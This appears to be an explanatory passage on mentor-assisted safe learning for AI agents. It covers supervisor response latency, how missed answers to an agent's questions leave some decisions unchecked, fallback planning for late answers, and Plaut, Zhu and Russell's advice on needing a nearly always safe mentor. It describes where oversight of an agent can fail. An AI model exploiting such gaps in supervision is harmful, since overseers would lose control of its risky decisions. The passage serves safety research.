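A nudge can arrive in time only if someone is watching, and a mentor has to answer before the agent acts. If a supervisor takes five seconds to reply, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in the meantime. The car would have to recognise an unfamiliar situation five seconds ahead or be able to wait safely for the answer. SABRE's fallback policy has to meet the same requirement.

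Even a small share of missed answers undermines the guarantee. When a single number describes each situation, an agent asks on the order of a million questions in 100 million steps. Nearly all are the random questions, and leaving a few unanswered only slows the agent's learning. But roughly 10,000, ignoring constants, come from unfamiliar situations. If the mentor misses 1% of those, the agent makes about 100 decisions without help, and nothing limits the harm a mistake in them can do. The number of such decisions can keep growing with the length of the run, even though the rate of questions falls.

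The robot could prepare for a late answer the way Chou and colleagues' planner prepares for a sensor reading. It would ask well before it reached the disputed place, plan a route for each possible answer, and take the cautious route if no answer arrived. This works only if a cautious route exists and the robot can foresee the question.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person becomes more careful after food poisoning, though their theory doesn't yet cover this. For high-stakes uses, Plaut, Zhu and Russell recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better not to use the agent if no such mentor exists.
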